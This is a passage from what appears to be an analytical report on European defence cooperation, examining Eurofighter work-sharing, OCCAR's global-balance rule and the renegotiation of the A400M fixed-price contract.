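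The money wasted by dividing the work is harder to estimate. GEC told the auditors that it could have done the work alone for a third less, but it had an interest in saying so, and its own Foxhunter radar, developed for the British version of the Tornado, had been very late and well over budget. The £662 million also covered more than the flight control problems. In 2011 the National Audit Office attributed 22 months of the Typhoon's total delay to the joint arrangements and 32 months to technical difficulties, which rigid work-sharing rules had made worse. It could not separate the costs in the same way. A national fighter would probably have had software problems too, but its builder could have put the whole system on one test bed much earlier.

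### A separate company for the engines

The partner states agreed in Turin in 1985 to have separate joint companies for the airframe and the engine, the same arrangement as for the Tornado. The airframe companies could not have built the engines, because fighter engines come from specialised firms such as Rolls-Royce and MTU. The split also let each country place engine work with its own engine maker. NEFMA signed the main development contracts in November 1988, and Britain then paid Eurofighter and Eurojet separately.

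Under a single contract, Eurofighter would have bought the engine like any other large component. It would have been responsible for the complete aircraft and would probably have charged for that risk. With two contracts, the governments deal directly with the engine makers and can see what the engine costs. But their agency has to make sure that the engine fits the rest of the aircraft, because it alone has contracts with both companies.

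If an engine company misses its weight target, the airframe company can reasonably blame it for the aircraft's poorer performance, and the customer has to work out who is responsible. At the time of the Turin agreement, the companies expected each engine to weigh 908 kilograms. By February 1986 the estimate was 960 kilograms, which added more than 100 kilograms to a twin-engined aircraft whose empty weight Germany wanted to keep below 9.75 tonnes. The designers had to save that weight elsewhere or persuade the governments to accept a heavier aircraft. The aircraft and engine teams set up formal links in Munich to catch such problems early.

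Eurojet also had difficulties. An MTU manager admitted to Sheppard that the company's first electronic control unit for the engine was "too heavy and unreliable", and MTU had to develop a replacement. But by November 1989, when the governments had still not chosen a radar, Eurojet had met all its scheduled milestones, and three test engines had run for a total of about 160 hours. The separate contract had at least protected the engine from the dispute over the radar.

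### Would one integrated company do better?

A single integrated company would employ the designers and run the factories itself. Its managers could put a whole task in one place, or move it away from a failing team, without asking a shareholder to give up work. The customer would also know who was responsible when work went wrong. This would have helped with the flight control software, where the consortium company was responsible for the result but had little power over the people producing it.

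In 1995 the National Audit Office recommended a more modest change, having one existing company lead future joint programmes. Barrie's sources said the partners had discussed giving British Aerospace this role on the Eurofighter. Ritchie also sees a case for a clear national design lead, with the lead country buying some equipment from abroad or developing it with others. He thinks this might be simpler to manage than a consortium of many nations and companies.

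The difficulty is agreeing on who should lead. In 1985 Dassault, the French aircraft maker, opposed sharing out the top management posts because it thought this inefficient. It may have been right, but it wanted to lead in practice, which the other firms would not accept. France left and developed the Rafale with a simpler management structure, but paid far more than it had expected. The four remaining firms could agree on a consortium company because none of them had to become a junior partner in another firm's business.

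The consortium form also lets the owners stay independent outside the joint project. They can keep their other customers and need not combine their whole workforces for one aircraft. Governments keep national firms that they can hire separately, as Britain did for maintenance. A full merger would be much harder to undo if the programme ended or the partners fell out.

Merging the companies would not necessarily merge the work either, because the customer governments could still insist on separate factories. Airbus has owned both the German and the Spanish parts of the Eurofighter business since 2000, and combining their assembly lines would probably have saved money. Each country kept its own line because its government was paying for aircraft and expected jobs in return.

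## Dividing the work: juste retour and OCCAR's global balance

Under juste retour, a government can expect its industry to receive a share of the work equal to its share of the order. In 1999 the defence minister John Spellar told the British Parliament that each partner's entitlement to Eurofighter work depended on how many aircraft it was buying (Hansard 1999). Britain was buying 232 of the 620 aircraft, so British industry's share was 37.42 per cent of the work by value.

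The same division gives the other production shares. They differ from the shares in development, which the partners had agreed a decade earlier.

| State | Share in development | Aircraft ordered in 1998 | Share in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 33% | 232 | 37.4% |
| Germany | 33% | 180 | 29.0% |
| Italy | 21% | 121 | 19.5% |
| Spain | 13% | 87 | 14.0% |

When the partners divided the development work, Britain and Germany each expected to buy 250 aircraft, Italy 165 and Spain 100. Germany later cut its order by 70, more than any other partner, and its share of the work fell by four percentage points. Britain cut its order by 18, but its share rose by more than four points because the others had cut theirs by larger proportions. Spain's share rose by one point even though it ordered 13 fewer aircraft. If Germany had cut another 40 aircraft and the others had kept their orders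 the same, its share would have fallen to about 24 per cent.

A government that cuts its order therefore gets fewer aircraft and also loses work to its partners. This had happened on the Tornado, where a German cut raised the British share. Actual work never matches such percentages exactly, so the memoranda the Eurofighter partners signed in December 1997 included ways to correct imbalances during the programme.

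Later cuts did not change the work shares in the same way. By 2011, according to the National Audit Office, the four states had contracts for only 472 aircraft, of which Britain was buying 160, or 34 per cent. But UK Defence Journal reported that when the British defence minister Luke Pollard answered questions about new aircraft for Germany and Italy, he still gave Britain's share of the work as 37 per cent. That share, which NETMA sets with the partners' agreement, entitles British firms to make many of the components for aircraft that Britain is not buying.

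Strict juste retour would not allow this, because if Germany keeps ordering while the shares stay fixed, it will eventually pay for more of the programme than its industry receives. But fixed shares save the partners from negotiating again. Heuninckx notes that states can usually change their quantities with each production tranche, and that negotiating new work shares then delays the next phase.

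Tying work to orders also gives governments a reason to announce large orders while the partners are still dividing the work. In a 2009 report on the A400M, the French Sénat noted that the German government had wanted 75 aircraft, a number thought to exceed what its forces needed. The German parliament later reduced the order to 60. The senators asked why Germany had wanted so many but gave no answer. In *European armament cooperation*, former OCCAR director Patrick Bellouard complains more generally that allies negotiating for industrial benefits sometimes give unrealistic accounts of their needs and of what their industries can do.

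### How strict the rule is

No general treaty or regulation defines juste retour. According to Heuninckx, states write their own version into the agreement for each programme, and the details can greatly affect the cost.

One choice is the period over which work and payments have to match. The strictest rule requires them to match in development and in production separately. A looser rule lets a state make up for missing development work with extra production work. This is difficult when the two phases have separate contracts, because when the first is signed nobody knows how many aircraft each state will buy or whether production will go ahead.

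States can also limit the rule to certain kinds of work. For example, they might let the best firm design the overall system but apply juste retour to the choice of components. They can also require either an exact match or only a reasonable effort to achieve one. If they require only reasonable effort, a prime contractor can leave a state somewhat short of work when moving a task there would make no technical sense.

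### Turning percentages into factories

An aircraft does not divide naturally into shares of 37.4, 29.0, 19.5 and 14.0 per cent by value. Suppose a state is entitled to 14 per cent of the work, but its firms can do only 9 per cent competitively. The partners can give the state less than its share, pay to build up a new supplier there, or give its firms part of a task that another firm could have done alone. The Eurofighter partners did the last two when they gave SENER a place in the engine company and divided the flight control software four ways.

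Final assembly is the most visible duplication. According to Eurofighter, the partners agreed when they began building prototypes in 1989 that each country would have its own assembly line. The sites were Warton in England, Manching in Bavaria, Turin, and Getafe near Madrid. All four countries still have assembly facilities, but in June 2025 they were producing only 12 aircraft a year in total, an average of three each. Eurofighter's chief executive, Jorge Tamarit Degenhardt, told Janes (2025) and other defence media that he wanted to increase this to 20 within three years and perhaps later to 30. At any of these rates, each site needs its own tools, floor space and trained staff.

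Most components, by contrast, are each made in one country and sent to all four assembly lines. This avoids some duplication, but each line depends on factories in the other countries. A long stoppage at the Italian factory that makes the left wing would eventually halt assembly in Britain, Germany and Spain as well.

It also means that a factory still has work after its own air force has received all its aircraft. Janes reported that after Germany received the last of the 143 Eurofighters then on order, the Manching factory would concentrate for a time on parts for aircraft assembled elsewhere. The RAF had received the last of its 160 a few months earlier. A partner that has finished buying therefore still benefits when another partner orders more aircraft.

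Heuninckx writes that governments also commonly set the principles for dividing work among subcontractors, which can make the supply chain much less efficient. To meet these requirements, firms from several partner states usually form a consortium, even to supply a single piece of equipment. The companies then have to decide who leads it, and their governments may care about the choice as much as they do.

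### The radar dispute

Two consortia competed to supply the Eurofighter's radar, one of the most valuable pieces of equipment on the aircraft. Ferranti of Britain led one, with Italian and Spanish partners, and offered a new design, the ECR-90. AEG of Germany led the other, with GEC of Britain and Hughes of the United States. It offered the MSD2000, which was based on the radar Hughes had developed for the American F/A-18 fighter. Britain favoured the ECR-90 and Germany the MSD2000.

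Both sides had good technical arguments. Adapting a radar that already worked should have carried less risk of delay. A new radar could be designed around what the Eurofighter was meant to do, and would leave the partners less dependent on American technology. Engineers could compare the two on range, weight, cost and likely delivery date, but for cost and delivery date they had to rely on estimates from companies that wanted the contract.

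But the choice also determined whether a British or a German firm would lead the work on fighter radar and gain knowledge that would help it win later contracts. All four governments had to endorse the result, and none would be persuaded by the technical case unless it was also willing to accept the industrial consequences.

Ferranti was in real financial trouble, so Germany had grounds for its objections besides supporting AEG. Britain had a legitimate concern about performance and an obvious interest in Ferranti's survival. Because each government's technical judgement coincided with its industrial interest, it is difficult to know what either would have chosen if both radars had come from the same country.

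GEC's purchase of Ferranti's radar business and Britain's guarantee to the German airframe firm ended the dispute. GEC had been the British partner in the rival German-led team, which could no longer count on its support after the purchase. The governments chose the ECR-90 in May 1990.

The dispute delayed the choice of radar, but the partners did not necessarily choose the wrong one. The ECR-90 went into production and equipped all four air forces. National programmes also have political fights over suppliers, but a single minister can settle those.

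### What OCCAR changed

Bellouard calls juste retour "poisonous" because it led to needless duplication and poor industrial choices, which caused delays and extra costs. He writes that OCCAR's founders set out to correct this and rejected the principle for both recruitment and industrial work. As a former director he is hardly neutral, but the governments that had applied juste retour had reached a similar conclusion by the time they signed the OCCAR Convention in 1998. The Convention's English text is in Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Verdrag inzake de oprichting van de organisatie voor gemeenschappelijke samenwerking op het* (1998), a Dutch government publication.

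In Article 5, the member states renounce the calculation of juste retour "on a programme-by-programme basis" and agree to pursue an overall balance across several programmes and years, which OCCAR calls global balance. The French Sénat calls it global juste retour, which is perhaps more accurate, because a state can still expect its industry to receive roughly what the state pays, but over a longer period and across more projects.

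Under Article 25, when OCCAR holds a competition for an individual contract, it should generally choose the most competitive offer rather than award the work according to the states' financial contributions. The word "generally" allows exceptions, and the article does not cover contracts awarded without competition. But it gives a programme manager grounds to refuse a weak bid from a country that is short of work.

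Article 5 also sets out the founders' hope that member states would develop complementary strengths, each relying on the others for some of what its forces need. A country could stop making a component that a partner made better, and supply that partner with something else in return. Under Article 6, each member must give preference to equipment it has helped develop within OCCAR. This matters because a government that has let its industry specialise needs some assurance that its partners will keep buying what that industry still makes.

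The founders did not rely on the long-term balance straight away. Annex III to the Convention laid down transitional arrangements for the first three years, from January 2001 to January 2004, with two thresholds. The Board of Supervisors had to take "appropriate actions" in either of these cases:

- a state's industry received orders worth less than 66 per cent of what the state had paid towards a programme, one of its phases or, in a complex weapon, a major sub-assembly;
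- the overall imbalance across all programmes exceeded 4 per cent.

The Board was to review the percentages after a year and to consider after three years whether the procedure could end. The annex did not specify what the Board should do. The Board could presumably steer later contracts towards the state that was short of work, which would mean departing from competition.

### A worked example

Suppose a state takes part in two OCCAR programmes. It pays €100 million towards the first, but its firms win only €60 million of work. It then pays €50 million towards the second, and its firms win €88 million of work.

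| | State pays | Its industry receives | Work as a share of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First programme | €100 million | €60 million | 60% |
| Second programme | €50 million | €88 million | 176% |
| Both together | €150 million | €148 million | 98.7% |

Neither programme satisfies juste retour. To comply, the partners would have to move €40 million of work into the country in the first programme and €38 million out of it in the second. Each move would take work from firms that had won it and give it to other firms.

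Under Annex III, the first programme also falls below the lower threshold, because 60 is less than 66, so the Board would have to act. It would not have to act if the state's firms had received €70 million, even though they would still be €30 million short. In the second programme, the state's firms receive €38 million more than the state paid, but the 66 per cent test applies only to shortfalls.

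Across both programmes, the state is €2 million short, or 1.3 per cent of its payments. This is within 4 per cent if the Board measures the imbalance against that state's payments, but the annex does not specify whether it uses those or the total for all states. Either way, the transitional rule could require the Board to correct a programme even though the state's overall account was almost balanced. Under global balance alone, the Board could leave both programmes unchanged.

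Balancing work across programmes is harder than it looks in a table because the programmes don't all happen at once. When the first ends, the state is €40 million short, and the second may not exist yet. Its partners can promise to take the shortfall into account later, but they cannot commit a future government to another project. A state that joins only one programme has nothing to offset a loss. Large members that take part in many programmes can wait much more easily.

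Money is also a crude measure of work. A €20 million wiring contract counts as much as a €20 million software design contract, although the second may give a firm knowledge it can use for decades. Two states could have balanced accounts while one did most of the design and the other mostly built parts to the first state's drawings. Juste retour has the same weakness, but under it a state can at least bargain over the kind of work in each programme before agreeing to pay.

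### The A400M under the new rule

OCCAR and Airbus Military signed the A400M contract in May 2003, during the transitional period. The programme was the first large test of whether states would accept a looser link between what they paid and the work they received.

The governments had made a promising start in December 1997, before OCCAR legally existed. They said in a statement of principles that participation would bring their industries major work opportunities, provided that this did not seriously harm the economy of the programme and that the firms were competitive in quality, price and delivery. The senators called this a reasoned version of juste retour.

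The 2003 contract had no clause called juste retour, but it had one on "work allocation", which the senators considered very close to the old rule. In principle the contractor was free to choose its suppliers and sites, but the customers still expected a return for their orders. For example, the senators doubted that industrial logic alone would have given the engine to a leaderless consortium of four firms.

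Shareholdings in the company that signed the contract also appear closely linked to the orders. Turkey ordered 10 of the 180 aircraft, or 5.56 per cent, and Turkish Aerospace Industries held 5.56 per cent of the shares. Belgium and Luxembourg together ordered eight, or 4.44 per cent, and the Belgian consortium Flabel held 4.44 per cent. These matches to two decimal places are unlikely to be a coincidence, although a share of ownership is not the same as a share of the work. EADS told the senators that the company had replaced two earlier ones mainly because the participating states had changed.

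In some respects, though, the A400M was much less fragmented than the Eurofighter. It had one final assembly line, in Seville. The four Eurofighter states each had their own, and three would have had to give theirs up to do the same. Separate teams managed the A400M's wing from Filton in England, the fuselage from Bremen, the engines from Madrid, the aircraft systems from Toulouse and the military equipment from Ulm. Germany, the largest customer with a third of the orders, asked for the wing but did not get it. Strict juste retour would not necessarily have given Germany the wing either, since it governs how much work a country gets, by value, and not which parts it makes.

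OCCAR may deserve only part of the credit. Airbus's factories already specialised in particular parts of its airliners, and Filton already worked on wings. Production is easier to concentrate when one company owns most of the sites and has divided the work that way before.

Giorgi (2026), in *European Programmes, National Views*, used the same programme to study how global balance works in practice. He built a model of the rule from OCCAR's founding texts and management procedures, and derived two hypotheses. The first was that the rule might not always stop larger states from securing most of the valuable work, leaving smaller partners with limited prospects. The second was that governments might prefer short-term national gains and so undermine the long-term balance. He tested both in a qualitative case study of the A400M, and compared it with two competing transport aircraft, the American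 C-130J and the Brazilian C-390.

He concludes cautiously that OCCAR did introduce new mechanisms, but that what states do in practice can limit how far the theory applies. This fits the senators' account of a programme that had no formal juste retour clause but had something similar in its contract.

The division of work gives some support to his first hypothesis. Turkey received fuselage sections, wing parts and wiring, and Belgium received leading edges and moving parts of the wing. Britain, Germany and France took overall responsibility for the wing, the fuselage and systems integration. Spain fits the pattern less well, because it bought only 15 per cent of the aircraft but received final assembly, the tailplane, the landing gear and military systems. Unlike Belgium, it had a company with experience of building military transports. Both the size of a state's order and its existing industry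 therefore seem to matter, as one would expect if OCCAR awards work on merit. In that case, a country with little industry will find it hard to acquire more.

One programme cannot show whether global balance works. A state that received too little work from the A400M might have received more from frigates or helicopters, as the rule allows. The A400M can show that governments pursued national shares within a single programme, as the second hypothesis predicts. Checking whether the accounts balanced would require each state's payments and its industry's receipts for every OCCAR programme since 2001.

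OCCAR's *Policies & Methods* page says that the administration records this information and the Board then considers "what action, if any," to take over an imbalance. This commitment is weaker than Annex III's, which required the Board to act once a threshold was crossed. The page mentions neither the 66 nor the 4 per cent threshold and gives no figures for any member. Article 5 also calls for annual progress reports on each programme, and Bellouard says that OCCAR produces an overall report every year.

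In a 2021 interview in The European, *Creating the instruments for transatlantic armament cooperation*, OCCAR's then director, Matteo Bisceglia, was asked whether the organisation had succeeded in creating a global balance. He said that nations had renounced juste retour to achieve one, but gave no figures. Governments may know more and may be satisfied, since membership has grown and no founder has left. But without published figures, outsiders cannot tell whether OCCAR has achieved a global balance or its members have simply stopped insisting on one.

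### The case for work shares

The best argument for work shares is that some governments would not pay without them. According to the Sénat, the German government demanded a strong industrial return from the A400M, while Spain wanted above all to enlarge its aerospace industry and prove that it could coordinate a major European military programme. If the partners had awarded all the work to the cheapest bidders, they might have divided it more efficiently, but Spain would have had much less reason to join and help pay for the aircraft.

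Juste retour also lets a parliament check what its country will get from a contract, because ministers can show members how much of the money will go to domestic firms when they vote. Under global balance, ministers may have to ask members to accept a shortfall now in exchange for work from a programme that nobody has approved. A parliament can reasonably be sceptical, especially if an election or a budget cut could end that programme before domestic firms benefit. Nobody can know how many of the A400M or Eurofighter states would have refused to pay if their firms had received no work, because governments never offered their parliaments the same aircraft on those terms.

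Employment is part of the appeal of work-sharing. The National Audit Office reported in 2011 that two British ministries estimated the Eurofighter directly supported 8,600 jobs at companies such as BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce and the radar maker Selex Galileo. It is less clear how many of these jobs depended on the work-share rule. Britain's strong aerospace firms would have won some of the work in open competition, and the government could have spent the money on something else that employed people.

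States also have a separate interest in keeping certain skills. An air force that relies on a foreign supplier for its radar may have to wait for repairs or changes, and a country that stops designing radars cannot quickly start again. Heuninckx accepts that the higher price of juste retour buys some industrial capacity, technology transfer and security of supply. Duplicate production lines can also help if one has problems. But in 2008 he doubted that security of supply still justified the extra expense within the European Union after the Cold War.

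That judgement is now partly out of date. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has made it more urgent for Europe to produce weapons quickly, and Britain, a partner in all three aircraft, has left the European Union. Spare capacity looks more valuable now. But the Eurofighter's four assembly lines provide only limited spare capacity, because a single factory makes each wing and fuselage section for all four.

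The argument about skills also does not explain why the shares must be so exact. A government that wants to keep its radar engineers needs radar work rather than 37.42 per cent of the value of the whole aircraft, which its firms could earn by making other things while the radar team broke up. The partners could protect skills better by listing the capabilities that each state insists on keeping and awarding everything else on merit. They might still argue if two of them listed the same capability, as Britain and Germany in effect did with the radar.

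European law limits juste retour less than one might expect. The legal scholar Martin Trybus argues that the rule would ordinarily breach the EU's founding treaty, because it restricts imports and the freedom to do business in another member state, and Heuninckx finds this argument convincing. But the treaty lets governments set its rules aside to protect essential security interests. They routinely do so for major weapons, so whether to keep juste retour is mostly a political choice.

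Experience from earlier programmes supports dividing work flexibly. Heuninckx reports that the most successful programmes had industrial partners with complementary skills, divided the work by cost-effectiveness and avoided duplication as far as possible. Partners with complementary skills also had less reason to dispute who did what, so their success does not prove that competing firms would do equally well if they divided work the same way.

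Governments could compromise between exact shares and a promise of balance at a later date by keeping a permanent floor like the one in Annex III. A minister could then tell parliament that at least two thirds of the country's payment would return as work in the same programme, and the prime contractor could place the remaining third with the best suppliers it found.

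## The A400M fixed-price contract and its renegotiation

OCCAR ordered 180 A400Ms from Airbus Military in May 2003, much as an airline buys airliners. A single contract covered both development and production, at a fixed price of about €20 billion in 1998 money, or roughly €110 million per aircraft. The price could rise with an agreed inflation formula, but not with the contractor's own costs.

### The commercial approach

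Governments called this the commercial approach and adopted it in a statement of principles in December 1997. According to the French Senate report *Conditions financières et industrielles de mise en œuvre du programme A400 M* (Masseret and Gautier, 2009), both the states and industry seem to have wanted it. Both had had bad experiences with the Eurofighter and with two British projects, the Astute submarine and the Nimrod early-warning aircraft. Governments had signed the Eurofighter's development and production contracts ten years apart.

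Under the statement of principles, one manufacturer would instead sign one contract for a set number of aircraft, at the same price for every state. It would choose its own suppliers, run the project as it saw fit and pay penalties if it delivered late. A state that withdrew would pay enough to protect the manufacturer and the other buyers. Governments would only check that the work followed the agreed principles. Masseret and Gautier call this an "eyes on – hands off" contract.

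The French government later told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the clauses drew on Airbus's civil contracts. The clauses gave the contractor more responsibility and more freedom to save time and money. In exchange, the states had less control, directly or through OCCAR, than in other arms programmes.

France had also taken outside advice from Pierre Lelong, a senior member of the national audit court, who reviewed the project for the prime minister in 1997 and 1998. He recommended that the governments negotiate like a civil buyer. But an airline usually orders an aircraft that the manufacturer is already developing for many customers, whereas nobody would have built the A400M without the states that were paying for it.

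### Why Airbus accepted

In July 1998, under British pressure, the governments opened an international competition for the order, and Airbus had to bid against Boeing and Lockheed. Germany then had a Russian manufacturer added. According to Masseret and Gautier, repeated competition pushed the prices of the aircraft and its engine unreasonably low. When OCCAR signed the contract, the A400M was supposed to cost about half as much as Boeing's C-17 and barely more than Lockheed's C-130J, which carries half the load.

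EADS, the parent group, also had a strategic reason to want the work: it hoped to balance the rise and fall of airliner sales with military production, as Boeing did. EADS was confident, and Masseret and Gautier write that its first mistake was to think of a tactical transport as an airliner "painted green". Airbus's engineers had little experience of military transports and seriously underestimated the aircraft's weight, the loads on its structure and the complexity of its mission systems.

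The timetable was also risky. Military transports usually take 10 to 15 years from the start of development to first delivery, according to a comparison prepared by EADS itself, but the contract allowed six and a half. Masseret told his fellow senators that, in his personal opinion, the governments had known when they signed that the contractor would miss this deadline.

Neither side paid for a programme to find and reduce the technical risks beforehand. Airbus Military said the states had refused to fund one, then estimated at $500 million, because they thought it belonged in the contract price. But the senators found that the company had not considered such studies necessary, because it believed it already had the know-how.

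The contract combined a new airframe, a new engine and new avionics (the aircraft's electronic systems). Masseret and Gautier illustrate the danger by supposing that each had an 80 per cent chance of being ready on time. If the chances were independent, the probability that all three would be on time was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The 80 per cent is an assumption, but with any similar figure, a project that needs all three is much more likely to be late than any one of them.

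### The engine

The governments had promised Airbus a free choice of suppliers, but they steered its choice of the most important one, the engine maker. Airbus's managers at first preferred an engine from Pratt & Whitney Canada, but the governments wanted a European one for reasons of sovereignty. After further negotiations, Airbus chose Europrop International (EPI), a consortium of Rolls-Royce, Snecma of France, MTU of Germany and ITP of Spain. It announced the choice on 6 May 2003, three weeks before OCCAR signed the contract.

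Airbus asked the governments to buy the engine themselves and supply it, much as the Eurofighter states did through their separate contract with Eurojet. The governments refused because they wanted a single company to be responsible for everything. Masseret and Gautier think that the governments were entitled to ask for a European engine, and that Airbus was wrong to agree without getting more time, money or control in return. They could not establish whether Airbus had asked for any of these.

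The engine's control software, known as FADEC, then held up the first flight. It had 275,000 instructions, compared with about 90,000 for the Airbus A380 airliner or the Rafale fighter, partly because it also controlled the propeller. Snecma built the main computer and MTU wrote the software for it. By early 2009 the engine had run for more than 2,500 hours on the ground and met its specifications, according to Snecma's parent company. But EPI lacked the paperwork showing how its engineers had developed the software, which it needed for civil certification.

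In the Senate's follow-up report, *Rapport d'information sur le suivi de l'A400M*, Auban, Reiner and Gautier (2012) add that the software's developers had not followed civil safety procedures. They also blame strict work-sharing among the engine firms, which, despite OCCAR's rule of global balance, had left some firms with tasks or certification procedures they had not mastered.

EPI's four members had equal standing until June 2007, when Rolls-Royce and Snecma took over the management. Masseret and Gautier attribute the trouble to this lack of leadership, weak supervision by EADS and the failure of one member, rather than to the decision to buy a European engine. Pratt & Whitney Canada would also have had to develop a new engine, because no suitable turboprop of the required power existed.

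### Delays beyond the engine

The A400M would probably have been late even without the engine problems that EADS emphasised in public. In early 2009 the software was delaying the first flight by about two years. EADS wanted three extra years before the first delivery and four before delivering an aircraft with all the contracted functions. Much of the difference came from the avionics.

The A400M needed a flight management system that could calculate its route and performance on civil routes, like an airliner's, and also handle airdrops and low-level flight over hostile terrain. Thales was late with the system, and EADS asked the governments to relax the system's specifications. EADS also said two other functions were beyond current technology. One would have worked out the aircraft's position from the shape of the ground below, without satellite navigation. The other, an option that France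 had not ordered, would have flown the aircraft automatically behind hills to hide it from radar.

Masseret and Gautier also reported that the empty aircraft would weigh 12 tonnes more than forecast. EADS maintained that it could still carry 37 tonnes, but the senators thought the extra weight might harm its performance on short or rough airstrips.

Airbus Military was also badly placed to manage any of this. It was a subsidiary of Airbus, but as prime contractor it needed Airbus's factories and engineers to follow its instructions. Its chief executive, Alberto Fernández, objected to the arrangement and resigned in 2002. EADS kept the arrangement until December 2008, when it moved its military transport business into Airbus. Meanwhile, the A380 had taken up most of the Airbus leaders' attention. Some people told the senators that it had also drawn engineers away from the A400M, though nobody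 had proved this.

Like Eurofighter GmbH, Airbus Military had signed the contract but lacked authority over the people doing the work, even though EADS owned most of the firms involved.

### What the customer could see

OCCAR had few ways to find out how far behind the project was. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that, before deliveries began, the states could monitor the timetable mainly by checking whether Airbus Military had passed agreed milestones. A customer can learn from a missed milestone that something is late, but not why, or what else will be late once the contractor has fixed it.

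| Event | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| First flight of the engine on a test aircraft | End of 2006 | December 2008 |
| Certification of the engine and its software | October 2007 | Still outstanding in February 2009 |
| First flight of the A400M | January 2008 | December 2009 |
| First delivery to France | October 2009 | August 2013 |

The delays emerged in stages. In 2007 Airbus Military admitted that the airframe was six months late. In June 2008 the King of Spain presided over the aircraft's public presentation in Seville, with all four engines fitted but without certified software to control them. In October EPI told Airbus Military that it could not get the software certified before June 2009. In December Airbus Military stopped committing to dates. On 9 January 2009, only nine months before the first delivery was due, EADS announced that the delivery would be at least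 three years late.

The software delay had also hidden other delays. Masseret and Gautier learned that the final version of the engine was more than a year late, which hardly mattered while everyone was waiting for the software. They suspected that people inside the company had been reluctant to report problems to their managers or the customer because nobody had agreed in advance how to handle such problems.

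In the meantime, the states had paid about €5 billion. The original contract required advance payments for production on fixed dates and let the states suspend them only to a limited extent, so the states had little financial leverage over a contractor that was falling behind.

Even with more information, OCCAR could not have acted on it alone. It had to ask the states, for example, to decide whether the engine needed a propeller brake. No government had the lead, and in principle the states did not know the details of one another's orders. The senators themselves had trouble obtaining the contract because it contained a confidentiality clause.

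### The right to cancel

The contract let the states abandon the programme and recover what they had paid if the first flight was more than 14 months late. The flight had been due in January 2008, so they could do this from the spring of 2009. Lawyers were still arguing in February about whether one state could do so alone. Jean Arthuis, who chaired the Senate's finance committee, thought it unrealistic to expect EADS to repay the money.

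Britain came closest to threatening to leave. In January 2009 its defence minister, John Hutton, told Parliament, "We cannot accept a three to four year delay". His position was fairly credible because the RAF already had 24 C-130Js and six C-17s. Germany needed the aircraft less urgently than its partners did, and its defence minister answered calls to renegotiate with the Latin maxim *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept).

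France had more to lose because it expected its capacity for transport within a theatre of operations to fall by about half between 2008 and 2012. Masseret and Gautier estimated that 50 A400Ms would cost France about €8 billion, compared with €12 billion for an American fleet of similar capacity. The C-130J would also take several years to arrive.

EADS put pressure on the governments mainly by refusing to make firm commitments. It would not guarantee a date for the engine software, and it wanted the states to take over the engine contract and its risk. Its representatives told deputies at the Assemblée nationale that it could not set a delivery date until it knew the date of the first flight, which depended on the engine computer. As a stopgap, it proposed supplying cargo versions of the A330 airliner or smaller Spanish transports, or extending the service life of some of the old Transalls.

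Nobody outside the company knew how large the extra costs would be. Bruxelles2 reported estimates of €2 billion to €5 billion, which management denied. In Airbus Defence & Space's press release *EADS fully committed to succeed in A400M programme* (2009), EADS would not give a figure beyond the €1.7 billion it had already set aside. The eventual overrun was €6.2 billion, more than the highest estimate Bruxelles2 had reported.

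The governments were wary of enforcing the contract because they depended on EADS for much more than the A400M. The French and Spanish states were also shareholders. Masseret and Gautier recommended renegotiation because they wanted EADS to pay for its misjudgement, but not so much that it could no longer develop new products. During 2009 the states agreed to a standstill, holding off cancellation while the two sides negotiated.

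### The terms of 2011

The two sides reached an outline agreement on 5 March 2010. The manufacturer told deputies at the Assemblée nationale that it had accepted a cut from 180 to 170 aircraft, while the states had accepted a price rise of 10 per cent, or €2 billion. The Polish aviation magazine Altair reported that the manufacturer had secured a limit of ten aircraft on the states' total cuts. Britain had considered giving up as many as six, but settled for two or three. Altair expected a final contract that June, but the parties did not sign it until 7 April 2011.

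Auban and colleagues set out the main terms, though they had not seen the amendment itself:

- The states would pay €11 million more for each aircraft, about €2 billion in all at January 2009 prices.
- They would waive €1.2 billion in penalties for lateness.
- They would advance another €1.5 billion, which the manufacturer would repay from export sales.
- They would keep 170 firm orders and turn the other ten into options, seven for Germany and three for Britain.
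- EADS would bear €4.2 billion of the €6.2 billion overrun.

On these figures EADS paid about two thirds of the overrun, but its final share depends on exports. It hoped to sell 280 to 300 aircraft abroad over thirty years. In 2012 Malaysia was the only country outside the original group with aircraft on order, and it had ordered four. The British defence ministry did not count on getting its money back. According to the National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2012* (2013), it treated its £175 million contribution as an increase in the programme's cost.

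The table compares the 2011 terms with strict enforcement of the 2003 contract. It assumes that the overrun does not include the penalties and that EADS used the export advance to help pay its share.

| | 2003 price and penalties enforced | 2011 terms, advance fully repaid | 2011 terms, advance never repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| EADS | Pays €7.4 billion | Pays €4.2 billion | Pays €2.7 billion |
| Customer states | Receive €1.2 billion | Pay €2.0 billion | Pay €3.5 billion |

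If exports repaid none of the advance, the states would have covered more than half of an overrun that the contract had assigned entirely to the manufacturer. The first column is somewhat artificial, because EADS might not have finished the aircraft on those terms.

The states did regain some control. Advances for production would now depend on progress instead of the calendar. The maximum penalty for further delay doubled, although the contractor could have six months' grace under certain conditions. The states would withhold some money until Airbus Military delivered nearly all the military functions, and the contractor agreed to provide more thorough progress reports.

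The states also kept most of the specifications and accepted a cut of no more than 1 per cent in the maximum load. Airbus Military could deliver the aircraft in six standards, starting with one that could do little more than carry cargo, but it would have to upgrade the earlier aircraft at its own expense. The engine stayed in the main contract, although EADS had tried to transfer the engine risk to the states.

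The same dispute soon returned when France and Britain tried to buy maintenance. In November 2011 Airbus Military told them it could no longer include the engine in its offer. Auban and colleagues thought the governments should ideally have negotiated support together with the aircraft. By 2012 neither Airbus Military nor the engine firms could confidently estimate the cost of maintaining such a new design.

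### Deliveries and capability

Under the new schedule, France was to receive its first aircraft in March 2013 and Germany its last in 2020. France's first aircraft arrived five months late, in August 2013. According to Großwald's *Signal No. 46 · Blueprint for 42.7; A400M mission validation* (2026), a defence newsletter, the German air force received its 53rd and last A400M only in April 2026. It now has the largest A400M fleet in the world, all at one base.

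The air force received all its aircraft before they had every capability it had ordered. In 2012 Airbus Military planned to introduce the last of the six standards before the end of the decade. Großwald reports that the German wing expects to reach full operational capability in 2026, but does not expect to bring its whole fleet to a common standard before 2033 or 2034. The wing also plans to test helicopter refuelling and automatic low-level flight behind terrain this year. EADS called automatic low-level flight unfeasible in 2009, and Germany had dropped the requirement by 2012, but the planned test suggests that the original specification may have been premature rather than impossible to meet.

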